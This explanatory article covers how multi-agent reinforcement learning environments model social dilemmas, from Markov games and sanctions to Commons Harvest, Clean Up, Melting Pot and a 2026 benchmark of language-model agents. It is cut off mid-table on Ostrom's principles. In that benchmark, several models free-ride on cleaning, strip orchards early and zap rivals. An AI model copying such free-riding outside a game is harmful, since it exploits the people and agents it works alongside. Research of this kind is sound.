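# Designing multi-agent reinforcement learning environments that capture social and economic phenomena

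## What is a multi-agent environment, and what makes one social or economic?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared simulated world, called an environment. Many environments are games or robotics tasks. Others contain orchards, markets or tax systems, and researchers build these to train software that will have to interact well with other software and with people, to test such software, or to study how cooperation and trade arise in human groups. The designer of such an environment decides what resources it contains, what the agents can do to one another, what earns reward, and whether any rule or authority exists. Those decisions largely determine what the agents can learn and what an experiment can show.

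### Learning from reward

A single agent learns in a loop, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes. The agent observes the environment and takes an action. The environment computes its next state and a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then uses the reward to adjust the agent's behaviour, and the loop starts again.

The state is everything about the world at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the position of every agent and every apple still on a tree. An observation is the part of the state that an agent sees, often a small window around its own position. If two states look the same to an agent, it treats them the same way, even when the best action differs. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. In current work the policy is usually a neural network that outputs a probability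 for each action, and it starts out more or less random. The reward is the agent's only guide to what its designer wants, so a badly defined reward can produce behaviour nobody intended, as Maisonhaute and colleagues warn.

Agents maximise a discounted sum of all their future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that is five steps away counts for about 5.9 today; with γ at 0.5, it counts for about 0.3. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Under either interpretation, an agent with a low γ has little reason to leave fruit on the tree so that more will grow. Choosing γ therefore means making an assumption about how patient agents are, even before the designer writes any social rules.

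### The Markov game

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. For N agents it consists of:

- S, the set of possible states;
- A₁, …, A_N, the actions open to each agent;
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and every combination of actions;
- O, the observation function, which fixes what each agent sees in each state;
- r₁, …, r_N, one reward function per agent;
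- γ, the discount factor.

The game is "partially observable" when O shows the agents less than the full state. At each step all the agents act at once, T produces the next state from their joint action, and each agent i receives its own reward. Agent i then tries to find a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), a probability for each action given its observation, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Rᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

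This is agent i's total discounted reward, averaged over all possible random outcomes. The π on the left has no subscript because it stands for all the agents' policies together. An agent's return therefore depends on the other agents' policies, which it cannot choose.

A Markov game with one agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and one with a single state is a matrix game, the payoff table of textbook game theory. The definition has changed little over time. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) used it for two players, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still builds on the N-player version.

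People who come to this model from economics are surprised that nobody gives the agents the rules. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that agents have to explore to discover how they can affect the environment and which behaviours lead to reward. Unlike the trader in an economics textbook, who already knows what a trade is, a learning agent has to discover trading by exploring.

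### Five harvesters

The reward functions determine what kind of game the agents play. Agents are a team if they all always receive the same reward, and pure opponents if one agent's gain is always another's loss. Most of social and economic life falls between these extremes, in mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

Suppose five harvesters share an orchard. Each can take a modest amount or overharvest. Overharvesting earns the harvester 6 but damages the trees, which costs each of the five 2, the culprit included. The culprit nets 4. The group as a whole loses 4, since it gains 6 and pays 10. What one harvester ends up with depends on how many of the other four overharvest:

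| Others who overharvest | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from restraint | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| Payoff from overharvesting | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Overharvesting wins by 4 in every column. A harvester that cares only about its own return will overharvest whatever the rest do, and five such harvesters finish at −4 each, although restraint by all would have left each of them at 0. This is a social dilemma: each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if all do so. (When the choice stretches over many steps of walking, picking and regrowth, researchers speak of a sequential social dilemma.)

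The top row of the table also shows why learning together is unstable. Suppose one harvester always practises restraint while the other four are still learning. As they discover overharvesting one by one, its payoff falls from 0 to −8, though neither its policy nor the orchard has changed. This is called non-stationarity. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains formally, an agent's expected return can change when others update their policies, even if its own policy and the environment stay fixed, and this breaks the convergence guarantees of single-agent algorithms. In the orchard, the ranking of the two actions stays the same as the others learn, but in other games it changes. For example, the best side of the road to drive on is the side everyone else uses, so it keeps changing while everyone is still experimenting.

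Littman measured how much the opponent matters in a simple soccer game on a four-by-five grid. He used a standard learning algorithm to train a policy against an opponent that moved at random. The policy won 99.4% of its games against that opponent, but only 26.1% against a simple hand-written one. When Littman froze the policy and trained a new challenger to beat it, the policy won no games. Two policies trained with an algorithm that plans for the worst possible opponent still won 35% and 37.5% of their games against challengers trained to beat them. How well a policy performs in a multi-agent environment therefore depends on the other agents it faces.

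The simplest approach is to ignore these difficulties and use independent learners, which each train on their own reward and treat the other agents as part of the environment. Littman warned that training two such learners at once had no mathematical justification and that they could get stuck early. Much of the work on social dilemmas uses them anyway, including *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). They suit this work because parties with separate interests seldom share a trainer.

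### Sanctions, norms and institutions

A sanction is a penalty that one agent imposes on another in response to its behaviour. The basic Markov game does not include sanctions, so *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) adds them. Its version of the game lists, for every state, the pairs (i, j) in which agent i can punish agent j. Punishing counts as disapproval, and not punishing counts as approval. All agents know which events are sanctions. The paper compares this to a car horn, which is unpleasant mainly because every driver knows what honking means. An agent that shoves another aside to reach an apple harms it but does not sanction it. In the paper's simulations, the sanction is a beam that "zaps" its target. In *Normative Modules* (2024), where agents communicate in ordinary language, it is a spoken reproach to an agent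 that picked the wrong fruit.

A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, backed by sanctions. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) collects other definitions from sociology, legal theory, logic and game theory, some of which reduce a norm to whatever most people do. The review also reports a distinction between conventions and essential norms, which matters for design. A convention, such as driving on the left, solves a coordination problem, and nobody gains by breaking it once it exists. An essential norm, such as not dropping litter, requires people to give something up. Restraint in the orchard is an essential norm, so a definition without sanctions would be of little use there. A norm under this definition need not be good. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that norms can sustain inefficient economies and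 discrimination, and that some are "silly rules", which groups enforce although their content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

"Institution" is the hardest of the three words to define. The economic historian Douglass North, in *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), defined institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings, including laws, conventions and norms, together with the way people enforce them. North added that institutions are the rules of the game and organisations are the players. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions* (1995), defined them as enduring regularities of human action that rules, norms, shared strategies and the physical world all help to structure. Both definitions include norms, which is awkward for anyone who wants to vary institutions and norms independently. In a simulator, it works better to define an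 institution more narrowly, as a lasting arrangement that makes, announces or enforces rules for a group, such as a court, a tax system or a market. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) comes closest to a definition that a programmer could implement. It treats institutions as bundles of artifacts, roles, actions and norms, defined separately from any particular group so that several groups can use the same institution.

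*Altared Environments* (2024) uses a simple model of social order from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast. In this model, a classification institution, such as a chief, a council of elders or a court, sorts every act into "punishable" or "not punishable", and ordinary members of the group do most of the enforcement.

### Four things a designer can set

A designer can change the physical mechanics, the rewards, the norms and the institutions. *Altared Environments* has all four. Sixteen agents live among berries of three colours. Under the mechanics, agents can plant berries, eat them and zap each other, and berries ripen faster the more one colour dominates the field. The rewards are 1 for eating a berry, 2 if it is the agent's favourite colour, and nothing for planting. The norm is to plant the approved colour, and an agent loses 10 when another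 zaps it. The institution is an "altar" in the middle of the map that displays the approved colour. This design lets researchers remove only the altar and compare the results.

The code, though, does not keep the four separate. A Markov game consists of states, actions, transitions, observations and rewards, and has no component for norms. The altar is an object that agents can observe. The rewards encode most of the norm, since an agent gains a net 10 for zapping a violator and loses 10 for zapping an agent that complied. For any published "norm", it is worth asking whether agents enforce it because the program directly rewards enforcement, as in the altar world, or for some other reason.

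Designers also need to distinguish mechanics from norms. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) separates regimented enforcement, which makes a violation impossible, from regulated enforcement, which allows it but uses sanctions to discourage it. A rule against taking a second apple is regimented if the tree cannot release one, and regulated if taking one brings a penalty. Only the regulated version can show why agents obey. Changing the rewards can also remove the dilemma. If each of the five harvesters received the group's total rather than its own takings, overharvesting would bring it −4 instead of 4. A norm would keep the original payoffs and add a penalty, which must exceed 4 to deter a selfish harvester and which someone must be willing to impose.

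A multi-agent environment is social when the agents' interests partly conflict and the agents can notice and respond to one another's conduct. It is also economic when they produce, hold, exchange or transfer scarce goods. Including fruit or coins is not enough to make an environment social or economic, and neither is making agents depend on one another. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, a survey of thirteen widely used environments, includes many interdependent agents, such as warehouse robots, squads of StarCraft soldiers and players of a Bomberman-like game. But the StarCraft soldiers all receive the same reward, so their interests do not conflict, while the players of the Bomberman-like game have little common interest. Level-based foraging, another environment in the survey, is a borderline case because its agents collect scarce items, some of which take two agents to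 collect, but have no way to hold each other accountable.

### Where these environments come from

The formal model, the Markov game, is older than the field. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman recalled learning only later that game theorists already knew the model as "stochastic games" and had results from 1953, before the single-agent model existed. Littman's 1994 paper covered only two players with exactly opposed interests. He had hoped to move on to games in which cooperation is possible, but twenty-five years later he doubted whether that general case, which includes every social dilemma, could be meaningfully solved. To find out what independent learners will do in a social dilemma such as the orchard, researchers mostly have to train them and observe their behavior.

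The landscapes owe more to social science. In *Growing Artificial Societies*, Epstein and Axtell (1996) built Sugarscape, a grid on which sugar grows. Each agent moves to the spot with the most sugar it can see and eats it. Moving burns sugar, and an agent that runs out dies. These rules produced unequal wealth and, once the model had seasons, migration. When Epstein and Axtell added a second good, spice, and let neighbours barter, a market appeared. Prices settled around a common level when agents only traded, but became far more erratic once agents could also reproduce and pass on culture. Mesa, a current modelling library, includes the trading version as a worked example, *Sugarscape Constant Growback Model with Traders*. Sugarscape agents do not learn from reward, however. Epstein and Axtell wrote the agents' behaviour by hand and observed its effects, whereas the designer of a learning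 environment writes the rewards and has to observe what behaviour results.

The vocabulary of norms comes from a third field, the research on normative multi-agent systems that Mahmoud and colleagues review. Programmers in this field wrote obligations, prohibitions and permissions explicitly into the agents. The BOID architecture, for example, gives an agent beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and an order of priority for when they conflict. A "selfish" agent and a "social" one differ only in that order. A reinforcement learner has no built-in component for norms, so a rule affects it only through its observations and reward.

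### Three purposes, three designs

Researchers build these environments to train agents to cooperate, to evaluate agents, or to model human society, and a design that works well for one purpose can work poorly for another. For example, rewarding each harvester for the group's total harvest makes sense when training five robots that belong to one firm. In an evaluation, the same reward would hide whether an agent holds back when doing so lowers its own reward. In a model of five fishing families, it would remove the conflict between each family's interest and the group's, which is what the model needs to explain.

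When the purpose is training, any design that produces good policies is acceptable. The same mathematical design can represent different things depending on its purpose. Vinitsky and colleagues, for example, use a public record of sanctions, and suggest that an engineer can treat it as a database that self-driving cars read and write, while a social scientist can treat it as gossip. The engineer can install a perfect database, but the social scientist has to account for gossip being patchy and sometimes false.

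Evaluation requires keeping some agents' behaviour fixed, as Littman's early soccer experiment did by freezing the learned policies. A later method places a newcomer in a background population of agents with fixed behaviour. *Normative Modules* varies how many background agents ignore a would-be authority and checks whether the newcomer learns to ignore it too. Critics of Littman's experiment asked why learning should stop, since an agent that keeps adapting could repair its own weaknesses. Littman conceded that stopping it was awkward but defended wanting a finished product that works without further learning. The critics' objection is stronger for social environments than for soccer, because a fixed population gives repeatable scores but cannot change its rules in response to the newcomer, as a real community might.

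Modelling human society is the most demanding of the three, because each mechanism must correspond to something in human life. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that most algorithms that reliably solve collective problems without a separate training phase let agents see one another's rewards, but people cannot broadcast theirs. Institutions raise a similar difficulty. North held that formal rules usually serve those with the bargaining power to make them, and seldom exist for the sake of efficiency. A designer who gives the agents a fair and competent court may get excellent cooperation, but leaves out how somebody came to want the court and was able to set it up.

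## How is a social problem turned into a game that agents can learn?

A designer usually starts by picking something that happens in real groups and working out who gains and who loses from each way of behaving. The designer then builds a small world whose mechanics produce those gains and losses, and runs it to check that the conflict is still there. In overfishing, for example, fishers have the same incentives as the five harvesters in their orchard. A simulator can represent the sea as a grid of squares and the fish as apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. The final check matters because distance, movement and regrowth can remove the conflict, or add a new one, without the designer noticing.

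### Greed and fear

For the second step, designers borrow from textbook game theory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, which gives four possible payoffs: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, S for cooperating with a defector, and T for defecting against a cooperator. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, which introduced the sequential social dilemma in 2017, used the standard conditions. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and an even chance of exploiting or being exploited (2R > T + S). There must also be a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. Three classic games cover the possibilities:

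| Game | R | P | S | T | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | Greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Fear |

The reason players fail to cooperate determines what could help. In Stag Hunt, a player that is sure its partner will cooperate does best by cooperating too, so a believable promise is enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a promise doesn't help, because a player that is sure its partner will cooperate still earns 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

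### Cooperation without a button

In these games, cooperating is a single move. In a grid world, the moves are steps, turns and perhaps firing a beam, and none of them is cooperative in itself. Stepping onto an apple is harmless in a full orchard but ruinous if it is the last apple in a patch. The 2017 paper therefore applied the labels to whole policies, using two thresholds on a measurable behavior, such as how often an agent fires at its rival. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one as defecting, and the rest as neither. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if the average returns from pairing policies labeled cooperating or defecting satisfy the conditions above.

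An agent in such a game has to learn how to cooperate or defect while it is still finding out which earns more reward, and one may be much harder to carry out than the other. The paper's two games, Gathering and Wolfpack, are simple by design, but they differ in how hard it is to cooperate compared with defecting.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and each collected apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. A player hit twice by the other's beam leaves the game for a while. Hitting someone earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. After 40 million steps of training, agents were aggressive where apples were scarce or removed players stayed out for a long time, and more peaceful where apples were plentiful.

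To find out what game this amounted to, the researchers took peaceful policies from the generous worlds and aggressive ones from the harsh worlds and played them against each other in every combination. They then averaged the returns into a two-by-two table. Where they found a dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. The greed is easy to see. The fear arises because two aggressive players take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none.

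In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the distance or the bonus for hunting together was larger. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, while others learned to find the prey and wait beside it for their partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs could match any of the three classic games.

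Both games could therefore produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a difference that the payoffs alone would not predict. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting in a pair is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the agents used the extra capacity for the harder behaviour. A designer who chooses between the two games is also choosing whether cooperation or defection is easier for new agents to learn.

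Patience also had a surprising effect in Gathering, where agents with a higher discount factor fired at rivals more often. Knocking out a rival takes time now but gives the shooter more apples later. The apples grow back on a timer no matter how many are eaten, so a patient agent has no stock to protect. In the shared orchard, by contrast, valuing the future gives the five harvesters a reason to leave fruit on the tree.

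### Commons Harvest: regrowth that depends on the stock

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues added that stock in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). In their game, now known as Commons Harvest, an empty square grows a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two squares. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* reused the game a year later with different numbers. The waiting times below are one divided by the probability, assuming the neighbouring apples stay where they are.

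| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step, 2017 | Average wait | Chance of regrowth per step, 2018 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps | 0.05 | 20 steps |

The rule in the top row creates the dilemma. Whoever takes the last apple in a patch gets the full reward of 1, but everyone loses the patch until the 1,000-step episode ends. An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, because all the future apples it lost by overharvesting would have been its own.

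In the first of three phases, which lasted about 900 episodes, groups of independent learners wandered about and ate the apples they came across, and the trees stayed full. In the second, each agent became good at finding apples, and together they stripped the map by around the middle of each episode, which left all of them worse off. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

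From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, eventually rising slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam, although the harvest curve alone might suggest they had learned restraint. In this version a hit removes an agent for 25 steps, and with enough agents out of the game at any moment, the others could pick freely without exhausting the trees. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the trained groups were much less sustainable.

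The researchers used four measures of group behavior to catch such cases. Efficiency is the total reward per step, and equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so it falls if they eat everything early. Peace is the number of agents not serving a time-out. During the recovery, efficiency and sustainability rose while peace fell.

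The beam also produced something like private property. In one experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire. It learned to keep the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. In another experiment, all the agents could fire, and the distribution of wealth depended on where the researchers placed walls, which a programmer might treat as a minor detail. Rooms with a single entrance led to unequal harvests, because the first agent to learn to guard a doorway could take most of the reward for a long time. That advantage disappeared when the rooms had extra entrances or the map had no walls.

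### Clean Up: a job nobody wants

Some contributions require work rather than restraint. Irrigation channels need digging out every year, and the farmer who does it loses a day's work while everyone gets the water. The 2018 paper modelled this kind of problem in Clean Up. Five agents eat apples in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and above a certain level of waste none grow at all. Each episode starts just above that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the river. An agent has to leave the orchard to clean, and whoever is in the orchard gets the apples that result.

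The paper calls both games intertemporal dilemmas, because defecting is the best choice over any sufficiently short period and the damage comes later. This makes learning hard, because the algorithm has to connect a loss now with a benefit many steps later. Clean Up is also difficult because an agent has to discover a useful job and keep doing it, whereas in Commons Harvest it can cooperate by doing less. Standard agents that maximized only their own reward failed to reach good outcomes in either game. When the researchers penalized agents for earning more than others, groups in Clean Up settled into having two of their five members do most of the cleaning.

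### Checking that the dilemma survives

With two players, a designer can check for a dilemma by filling in a two-by-two table. With five players the full table has 32 cells, so researchers use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It has two curves. C(x) is the payoff to a player that cooperates when x of the others also cooperate, and D(x) is the payoff to a player that defects in the same company. For N players, the game is a social dilemma if:

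- everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: C(N−1) > D(0);
- everyone cooperating beats cooperating alone: C(N−1) > C(0);
- defecting pays more when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

The table of five harvesters in the previous section lists the values that a Schelling diagram would plot. The game it describes meets all three conditions, and it involves both fear and greed because overharvesting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do.

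The payoffs in that example came from arithmetic, but nobody can calculate them for a grid world, because the payoff to "cooperating" depends on how well an agent walks, picks and cleans. The 2018 researchers therefore trained agents in altered versions of their games. In Commons Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the other agents a small share in the group's reward so that they would clean. They then measured the returns for each mix of cooperators and defectors and found that both games met the conditions.

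This check establishes a dilemma only between the particular policies that the researchers trained, and other policies might escape it or create another. Perolat and colleagues, for example, drew a diagram for the choice between firing the beam and never firing it. Late in training, firing brought an agent a higher return whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for all twelve agents to fire, even though the average return was highest when seven of them did not. The beam had created a second social dilemma in addition to the one about apples. The diagram also changed during training. After 500 episodes, an extra non-firing agent lowered everyone's return. After 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were non-firing, another one raised the returns of the agents that fired and lowered those of the rest. A designer who intends to train agents for a long time should therefore draw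 the diagram more than once during training.

### Melting Pot: testing agents among strangers

All these experiments observed agents with the partners they had trained with. Littman's soccer players had already shown how misleading that can be, and in a social setting a group can also develop habits that no outsider shares. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) built a test that places agents with unfamiliar players. The map, the objects and the rules of movement and growth make up the physical world, which they call a substrate. A substrate plus a background population makes a test scenario. Developers may train their agents on the substrate for any length of time and by any method, but the agents meet the background population only in the test, where they can no longer train. The score is the average return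 of the agents under test, excluding the background players.

The tested agents outnumber the strangers in resident mode scenarios and are outnumbered in visitor mode. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a maker of self-driving cars, which cannot know whether its cars will be rare or make up most of the traffic. A universalization test fills every place with copies of one policy, which exposes groups that succeed only through a fixed division of labour. In Clean Up, a policy that always eats may do well beside one that always cleans, but five copies of it would run out of food because none of them would clean.

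The strangers are trained agents, which reduces the effort needed to create new tests. The designers reward them for particular events, such as cleaning a square of river, and then link the resulting behaviours with short scripts. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes how this allows different problems to be set on the same river. In one Clean Up scenario, three tested agents join four altruists who clean whatever happens, so the tested agents do best by eating. In another, three free-riders join the tested agents, who have to do all the cleaning without giving up. In a third, one stranger cleans only while at least two others are cleaning, and in more suspicious versions it waits for three.

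The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. Version 2.0 has over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and lets players have different roles. Besides Clean Up and several forms of Commons Harvest, the suite includes team contests, shared kitchens and Allelopathic Harvest, where players must settle on one colour of berry to plant.

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms on each substrate. They also trained "prosocial" versions in which the agents shared their rewards, except on substrates where one side's gain is the other's loss. When tested with agents they hadn't trained with, the prosocial agents scored lower on average than the selfish ones. Some had done just as well as the selfish agents in training, but they had met only cooperators there, and defectors exploited them in the test. Sharing rewards also makes it harder for an agent to tell whether its own actions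 helped, so some agents learn to do little. The exception was Clean Up, where only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random, because selfish ones never got the river clean.

This result doesn't show that selfish training is better overall, because the score counts only what the tested agents earn. Being exploited lowers it even if the strangers benefit. Leibo and colleagues found that the strangers earned more on average when playing with prosocial agents. The overall pattern held in version 2.0, but with more exceptions. Prosocial agents now did best in Clean Up, two forms of Commons Harvest, and the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt substrates. A year earlier, Stag Hunt had been one of the examples of prosocial agents' fragility. The simplest of the three algorithms also moved from last to first, probably because of an addition that keeps rewards on a common scale.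 Agapiou and colleagues warn against treating their results as a verdict on any algorithm.

The scores can also be misleading. They normally rate an agent on a scale from the performance of an agent that moves at random to that of one trained on the test itself. In a substrate called Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent appeared to do well, although none had learned to cooperate.

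### The 2023 contest

In 2023 a contest opened Melting Pot to outside teams. According to *Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, it aimed to test how well agents could adapt their cooperative skills to new partners in unforeseen situations. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round used 51 scenarios they had not seen. The winning entry relied on a hard-coded policy written for the particular substrates.

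Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined what the scores had measured. They labelled each scenario with the social abilities it seemed to require, and fitted a statistical model in which an agent is more likely to succeed the further its ability exceeds the scenario's demand. They then used the model to estimate each agent's abilities from its results, and found that some low-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities than entries ranked above them. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperation.

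Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team had optimised for scenarios with low social demands, though the pattern does not prove intent, since a team with generally competent agents would also do well in them. The analysis also depends on labels that Tešić and colleagues want to refine. Under Melting Pot's rules, an agent that never cleans gets an excellent score in the Clean Up scenario with four altruists. An average over many scenarios can therefore make that agent look like a good cooperator unless someone also checks what happened to the background players. The contest's organisers made this comparison in *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* and used it to argue for additional measures. The next contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), moved to language-model agents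 and again kept its test scenarios hidden.

### OpenSocialJax: hidden rules and new maps

A hard-coded policy can win because its developer knows the physics in advance. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) removes this advantage by rebuilding Clean Up and Commons Harvest so that the map and some of the rules change between episodes. It tests eight language models on these games. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules, so agents can use what they learn in later trials. The models do not train during the test, but they carry short written notes and an automatic record of their observations from one trial to the next.

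In OpenCleanup, waste comes in five colours and three shades, and an agent has to lighten dark waste in stages before it can clear it. The agent makes a cleaning tool by picking up two basic tools in order. Seven of the 16 possible ordered pairs have an effect, and the seven effects can be assigned in 16!/9! = 57,657,600 ways. In OpenHarvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine its reward and how fast its square regrows, which gives 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sets of rules. The ripeness that gives the highest reward need not be the one that regrows fastest.

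Guo and colleagues checked both games with Schelling diagrams, using a method unavailable to earlier designers. They told copies of one model, GPT-6-Luna, to care either about the whole group or only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, both fear and greed gave agents a reason to defect. In OpenCleanup, only greed did, because a lone cleaner among defectors still earned more than a defector in a group where nobody cleaned and there were therefore no apples. In this respect, OpenCleanup is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

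The first experiment put five copies of the same model in each world. In OpenCleanup, almost every model improved sharply from the first trial to the second, once it had worked out some tools. The researchers also tracked how evenly the agents split the work, using an "effective number of cleaners", 1/Σsᵢ², where sᵢ is agent i's share of the cleaning. Five equal shares give 5, while one agent doing 60% and the others 10% each gives 2.5. For nearly every model, this number fell over the trials as the work became concentrated among fewer agents.

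A fall can mean sensible specialisation or free-riding, and the total amount of cleaning helps to distinguish them. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B maintained a high level of cleaning and kept their returns up. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less. Some agents wrote in their notes that they had decided to harvest and leave cleaning the river to the others.

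In OpenHarvest, every team exhausted the orchard before the trial ended. Eating the last apples just before step 400 would be reasonable, since they are worthless afterwards, but most teams stripped the trees early and did not improve with experience. Ignorance does not explain this, since the instructions told the agents that a patch eaten bare never recovers, and most models learned a similar share of the hidden payoffs. By the end, GPT-6-Sol had learned 78% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 had learned 76%, but Claude earned more, with 13.5 points per agent compared with 10.2. Claude waited for apples to reach their most valuable stage far more often and kept its orchard alive longer. Even so, from the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because the other agents, which were copies of the same model, would take the apples anyway.

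Each model played only three sets of rules per game, out of tens of millions, so small differences between models mean little. Every agent was also told that only its own apples counted towards its score. The experiments therefore show what these models do when given a selfish goal and no way to talk, and models with a different goal might behave differently.

In a second experiment, five different models shared a world. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude's own return was far lower than when it played with copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped holding back after its agent wrote that "Apples held back mostly go to others", and the orchard ran out as early as it did for the weaker teams. Much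 of the difference between the two games comes from their mechanics, since one agent can clean the river for all five but can't stop the other four from eating by holding back itself. Agents in OpenHarvest could also zap each other, which sent the target back to its starting point and froze it for 12 steps. Claude's agent tried this once or twice on the worst offender and noted that it hadn't worked.

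## Which institutions, norms and incentives should be built in?

OpenHarvest let its agents penalise one another, but it had no rule about who deserved a penalty and no designated enforcer. A designer can add such a rule, or a tax, a court or a contract. Each addition changes what the agents can learn and may also predetermine part of the result.

### Reasons for and against adding an institution

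The choice depends first on the research question. To test whether agents will start punishing overharvesters on their own, a designer should let them impose penalties but not reward them for doing so. Collecting fines automatically would ruin this experiment. To test whether small fines that grow work better than one large fine, the designer should build in the fines from the start and can have the environment collect them automatically.

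If the environment models people, or trains software that will interact with them, evidence from human groups is also relevant. Elinor Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people overharvested a shared resource. When the experimenters let them talk, they overharvested less and earned more as a group, although game theory predicts that talk without binding promises changes nothing. A way for agents to communicate would therefore be a sensible first addition to OpenHarvest.

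It also helps if the designer can switch the institution off and leave everything else in place, as with the altar in *Altared Environments*. Ostrom's framework for analysing institutions makes such switches easier to plan, because it sorts rules by what they do. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026), a study of how three open-source software communities govern themselves, lists its seven types, and they fit a Markov game fairly well:

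- position and boundary rules fix the roles and who may enter them, and so determine the set of agents;
- choice rules permit, require or forbid actions;
- information rules shape the observations;
- pay-off rules assign rewards and penalties;
- aggregation rules, such as majority voting, combine several agents' actions into one decision, which is a job for the transition function;
- scope rules limit the outcomes, and so the states, that the group may bring about.

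The fit is loose for choice rules, because a forbidden action has to remain possible if anyone is to break the rule.

Designers most often fail to meet the condition that the institution must not already contain the result. Ostrom pointed out that making a rule is a social dilemma, because everyone benefits from the rule whether or not they helped make it, and that enforcing it is another. The altar world rewards enforcement directly, so it can show what an announced rule adds, but not why anyone would enforce a rule when doing so leaves them worse off.

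### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's research is an obvious source of candidates. Ostrom compared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed for a long time, sometimes centuries, with others that had collapsed. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009), Ostrom recalled spending weeks looking for specific rules that the successful cases shared and finding none. More general regularities separated the successes from the failures, and Ostrom published eight of them in 1990 as design principles. The second column of the table below gives a simple way to program each.

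| Principle | A simple version in code | What the designer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A list of agents that may harvest, and an edge to the orchard | Whether outsiders can trespass |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | A harvest share that grows with work done | How to measure work |
| Users help to make the rules | A vote among several quotas | Who writes the options |
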